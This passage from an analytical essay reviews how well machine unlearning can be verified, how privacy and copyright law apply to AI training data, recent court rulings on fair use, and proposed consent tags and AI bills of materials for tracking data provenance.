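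Crudely training a model against an unwanted answer damages its writing in general. A gentler method, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens this training as the answer becomes less likely. On a benchmark about invented authors, NPO made the model forget more for a given loss of ability than the crude method did. Giving more weight to preserving other knowledge improved both forgetting and general ability up to a point, beyond which forgetting got worse.

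Which method looks best depends on what researchers measure. In one set of matched tests in the survey, the GradDiff method suppressed the target data strongly, but the model differed noticeably from one never trained on that data. This lowered GradDiff's privacy score, and it ranked higher when privacy was left out. The difference matters for erasure because unusually bad performance on someone's data may reveal that the model was once trained on it.

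Ideally, researchers would check a removal by comparing the model with one retrained without the data, but this is often too expensive for a large model, so they rely on indirect tests. They try to extract the data with varied prompts and repeated sampling, or run membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in the training set. They also check whether the information returns after a little further training or after compressing the weights. Xu and colleagues report that such recovery tests can show that a seemingly successful removal failed. The tests can also wrongly suggest that data remains, by drawing out text the model never learned, so researchers need to run them on unfamiliar text as a control.

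One experiment on a medical model with 8 billion weights shows how hard the results can be to interpret. After the researchers removed 100 question-and-answer items, the membership inference score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model still answered 73% of the removed questions correctly. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model worked out the answers from its general medical knowledge or retained something from the items.

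*Deep Unlearn* (2024) found that the field had no reliable way to measure whether information was gone and no consensus on the best way to remove it. The 2026 survey describes better tests, but passing them shows only that a model withstood the attacks researchers tried, at the time they tried them. Few studies check whether removal lasts through later updates. This evidence falls short of the Board's test for an anonymous model, which covers every reasonably likely method. Unlearning can also create a new leak, because someone who has the model from before and after a removal may be able to compare the two and find out what the company removed.

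Chat history can also be hard to erase. Some chatbots keep summaries of past conversations as memory, and deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete its summary. In one test in the survey, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories, deleted the original records, and could still extract some of the secrets from the summaries. When they deleted the summaries too, no secrets leaked in the settings they tested.

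In 2023, Zhang and colleagues noted "a lack of known use cases in industry practices" for unlearning. That still seems true of erasure requests in late 2026. The experiments that Xu and colleagues compare use benchmarks and prototypes, and no major developer appears to have said publicly that it answers such requests by unlearning. In the 2024 dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI reportedly offered to block the data, which is a guardrail rather than unlearning.

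## Consent, copyright and provenance across the data lifecycle

A developer that never recorded which web pages mention a person can't unlearn that person's data, because it doesn't know which SISA shards to retrain or which stored updates to subtract. The second paper, *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, bases its thesis on dependencies like this one. Zhang and colleagues call the usual remedies, such as machine unlearning, "fragmented solutions", because each covers one part of the data lifecycle but needs information from others. They want developers to record consent and licences when they collect data and keep those records with it through training, deployment and onward distribution.

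The paper borrows eight stages of dataset development from earlier work by Khan and Hanna, widens the last one, and matches seven challenges to them:

| Challenge | Problem formulation | Collection | Cleaning | Annotation | Training | Evaluation | Deployment | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting consent and licences | × | × | | | | | | |
| Transparency and access | | × | | | | | × | |
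| Changing or withdrawing consent | | × | | | × | | | |
| Provenance and attribution | | × | | × | × | | × | |
| Side effects of protection | | × | | | × | × | | |
| Continuous monitoring | | | | | | | × | |
| Downstream distribution | | | | | | | | × |

Going by the paper's text, data collection bears on five of the seven challenges and data cleaning on none. Leaving out cleaning is odd, because that is when developers try to filter out personal data, and they can easily lose track of where text came from in the process. If a program merges 20 copies of a post into one, somebody has to decide whose permission counts.

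The thesis is plausible, although the paper doesn't test it. Even differential privacy, which seems to need no records, protects a whole person only if the developer knows which data are about them. But the stages mostly depend on earlier ones, not later ones. A developer needs records from collection onwards to remove a website's text after training, but it can leave the site out of its crawl without relying on any later stage. In practice the lifecycle perspective mainly requires good record-keeping at the start, which is a more modest demand than the "integrated and holistic framework" the authors call for.

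### Where privacy and copyright differ

Zhang and colleagues compared privacy and copyright law, treating legitimate interest as the exemption from privacy rights and fair use as the exemption from copyright. The US Federal Trade Commission had already linked the two areas of law, warning in 2023 that training on protected works or personal data without consent might break copyright or privacy law.

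The two exemptions don't match well. A person can still object to processing that rests on legitimate interest, whereas a copyright owner has no such right against a fair use. The two laws also apply to different outputs. Output that paraphrases a web page to say where someone lives may breach data protection law, but it doesn't infringe copyright in the page, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Reproducing a recent poem about a lighthouse may infringe copyright without breaching data protection law.

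Some computer scientists have nevertheless proposed privacy-style tests for copyright. Their reasoning is that a model can't have copied a work if it would have been about as likely to produce the same output without ever seeing that work. One version, near access-freeness, requires this for every protected work and every output z:

p(z) ≤ e^α × q(z)

p(z) is the probability that the real model produces z, and q(z) is the probability that a "safe" model, such as one trained without the work, produces it. If α is 0.7, the real model is at most about twice as likely to produce z as the safe one.

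Lawyers and computer scientists at Tel Aviv University and the Technion argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) that this measures the wrong thing. They say US copyright law exists to encourage new work, so it deliberately lets later authors borrow ideas, facts and methods, whereas a privacy test treats any strong influence as a fault.

Such a test can be too strict. Jay Robert Nash wrote books presenting a theory about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger, citing evidence such as physical differences between Dillinger and the corpse. CBS drew heavily on the books, and a court held that it could, because copyright did not protect the theory or the evidence. But a model that learned the theory only from Nash would fail the test, since a model that had never seen his books would be very unlikely to produce it.

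The test can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph passes the test for the photograph, because there is nothing to leave out of its training data. Its output may still infringe Goldsmith's copyright if it reproduces original elements of her picture that survive in Warhol's.

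This criticism applies to only part of the second paper. Privacy and copyright law both require a developer to know where a text came from and on what terms, so one set of records can serve both. But the authors also recommend differential privacy as part of a shared guardrail, where treating the two together does not work. Privacy and copyright can even conflict over attribution, since a licence may require the developer to credit an author by name while a privacy filter removes names.

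### Can authors withdraw consent?

Zhang and colleagues write that copyright law lets authors withdraw consent for the use of their works, and compare this with the right to be forgotten. They cite section 203 of the US Copyright Act, which is much narrower. It lets an author end a licence or transfer that the author signed in 1978 or later, generally during a five-year window that opens 35 years after signing. The author must give at least two years' notice, and works made for hire don't qualify.

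A novelist who licensed a book for AI training in 2023 could end the licence in 2058 at the earliest. Even then, the licensee could keep using any derivative work it had already prepared under the licence, and an AI company would presumably argue that its model is such a work.

The bigger problem is that section 203 only ends permissions an author has given, and in most current disputes the authors gave none. Someone whose book a developer copied without a licence has nothing to terminate and has to sue for infringement, and the developer will answer that the copying was fair use. An author who grants a licence can negotiate a right to withdraw, but that right comes from the contract.

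### Training and fair use in the courts

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, in a case about a system that was not generative. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on questions that contractors wrote from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors place above court opinions. The search engine returned passages from public opinions and never showed users the headnotes. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the copying was not fair use. ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

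ROSS argued that copying inside a training process had a different purpose from showing headnotes to lawyers. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court accepted that the purposes were arguably slightly different but gave more weight to the purpose of the finished product. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying".

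The leading ruling for developers of generative models is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which a trial court decided in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, ruled only on the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

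The next major ruling may come from New York, where authors and publishers including The New York Times are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Stein approved 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that OpenAI has quoted a US government brief in its favour.

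The rulings so far support the second paper's view that the early stages are important. ROSS lost largely because of what it set out to build, which is part of problem formulation. Anthropic lost part of its case because of how it collected some of its books.

### Do the weights contain copies?

If a model's weights contain copies of protected works, a company that distributes the model also distributes those copies. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether models contain such copies. The English High Court rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Getty's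 case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Both the evidence and the result differed. ChatGPT could recite the lyrics when given simple prompts. That is good evidence that the model had memorised those songs, but not much evidence about the millions of other works in its training data. A court could sensibly consider memorisation work by work, much as the EDPB wants regulators to assess personal data model by model.

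The CJEU may not settle the matter soon. In his advisory opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) concludes that training a language model involves acts of reproduction. But he considers the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. A claimant who can't find out what a company trained on may therefore never get a ruling about training. Szpunar does address answers that the Gemini chatbot builds from articles it retrieves, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he suggests Google could be liable if those answers infringe.

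### Consent tagging

In *Tag Your Fish in the Broken Net* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the same nine researchers propose a system to produce some of the missing records. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay out of certain pages or directories, but someone who posts on the site has no such control. A consent tag would give each post its own permissions.

Suppose Ana posts a photograph of her garden:

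1. Her browser extension holds a private key, a matching public key and her list of permitted crawlers. She has blocked OpenAI's GPTBot and allowed Google's Googlebot.
2. The extension computes a hash of the post, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. It signs the hash with her private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.
3. It sends the hash, signature and permissions with the upload, and the website's server stores them with the photograph.
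4. When a crawler requests the page, the server checks the permissions. It hides the photograph from GPTBot, but sends it to Googlebot with the tag written into the page's code.
5. The server logs the collection on a blockchain, and Ana gets a notification. Whoever holds the photograph must keep the tag with it and log each transfer or use in training.
6. To withdraw consent, Ana sends the hash and her public key to the blockchain and signs a fresh random number. Someone who had merely copied the tag from the page couldn't do this, because it requires her private key.
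7. A program on the blockchain checks the signature and notifies everyone who holds the photograph. They delete it, start retraining or unlearning if they have trained a model on it, and log that they have finished.

Ana never has to reveal her name. However, a user who sets no preferences allows every crawler by default, and silence isn't consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act.

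Zhang and colleagues built a small social media site, a crawler, a Chrome extension and programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The delays they measured would be minor for a website. Tagging added about 5 milliseconds to a 1 MB post, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the request itself. Large database queries took about 20 milliseconds longer, but ordinary caching and indexing nearly eliminated the difference.

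The blockchain result is less convincing. The team reports that one Ethereum transaction can hold over 47,000 consent entries, assuming a limit of 30 million units of gas, the network's measure of computing work. That comes to about 640 units per entry. But writing one new hash into a program's permanent storage on Ethereum uses at least 20,000 units, so one transaction could store at most 1,500 hashes, even without their signatures. The 47,000 figure therefore can't apply to the design in the paper, where the program stores a hash and a signature for every tag.

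The team built little of the machine-learning side. It wrote a script to trigger retraining and a module to keep consent records, but no real training system for them to control. The prototype shows that a tag can travel from a browser to a dataset. It does not remove data from a model, which is left to the unlearning methods already described.

### Four difficult cases for consent tags

If Ben posts a photograph of Ana, his extension signs it. Ana has no tag, receives no notifications and can't withdraw anything, even though the photograph is her personal data. If Cara took the picture, she probably owns the copyright, but she is excluded too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tags work only when people post their own material. A signature proves that someone controls a key, not that they made the picture or appear in it.

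Editing a copy breaks the link too. If Dev downloads Ana's garden photograph, crops it and posts it again, the new file has a different hash, so nothing connects it to her tag and Dev can allow any crawler to use it. The authors suggest that watermarks could improve tracing, but did not test this.

A dishonest crawler can avoid the system by posing as an ordinary browser and discarding the tags it finds. The server may have other defences against bots, but the permissions work only on crawlers that identify themselves. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the framework "with good actors in mind" and that outside auditors may have to check whether companies delete data. Tags would be most useful with companies that already want to comply, or that a regulator can inspect.

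The fourth difficulty is that nobody can delete records from the blockchain. When Ana withdraws consent, she publishes her public key, and anyone can then check which other tags the same key signed. Someone could also recover a short deleted post by hashing likely texts until one matched. These records may well be personal data, in which case Ana could have a right to have them erased. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the EDPB advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Ana could reduce the risk by using a new key for each post, which the design allows. Adding a secret random value to the post before hashing it would also help, but the prototype doesn't do this.

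### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their licences. Zhang and colleagues propose an AI bill of materials that also covers the licences of works used in training, along with "encrypted consent information". They give no example, but an invented entry might read:

- Source: 4,100 recipes from a cooking website, collected on 3 March 2026
- Rights holders: 212 contributors
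- Licence: Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which requires credit
- Personal data: contributors' names, and faces in 380 photographs
- Consent: encrypted list of consent tags, six of them withdrawn
- Used in: second training run, shards 2 and 7
- Passed on to: one research partner

With this entry, the developer would know which shards to retrain after the six withdrawals and which partner to notify. It still couldn't tell which recipe had shaped a particular answer, so it would struggle to give the credit the licence requires. Xu and colleagues recognise that this makes attribution hard, and harder still when the answer is a hallucination.

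The right level of detail is also difficult to choose. An entry for a whole website takes little work to produce but doesn't help one contributor find her recipe. An entry for each person creates another collection of personal data, which is presumably why the authors want the consent information encrypted, though they don't say who would hold the keys.

### Standards and duties in 2026

Simpler versions of both proposals now exist, including robots.txt. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, also set up a working group to define common terms for preferences about how AI uses content. A website could state these preferences in robots.txt or send them with a page. They resemble the permissions in a consent tag but lack the signature, the log and the means of withdrawal, and they still mainly give control to the website's owner.

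In the EU, such signals can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and for online works the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. An artist's consent tag might therefore count as a valid reservation, though a tag from someone who merely reposted the work would not. The second paper omits this advantage because it covers only American copyright law.

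Bill-of-materials formats had already begun to cover AI when the paper appeared. CycloneDX, a widely used format, added machine-learning models and datasets in June 2023. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has fields for how a dataset was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information. These fields describe whole datasets, so a company would still need a separate system to track each person's consent.

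The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and, for scraped material, list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. A national newspaper could probably learn from the summary that a developer had scraped its site. Someone with a page on a small website might not find the site listed, and even if it was, they couldn't tell whether the developer had taken that page. The searchable list of scraped web addresses that the EDPB recommends would be more useful to them.
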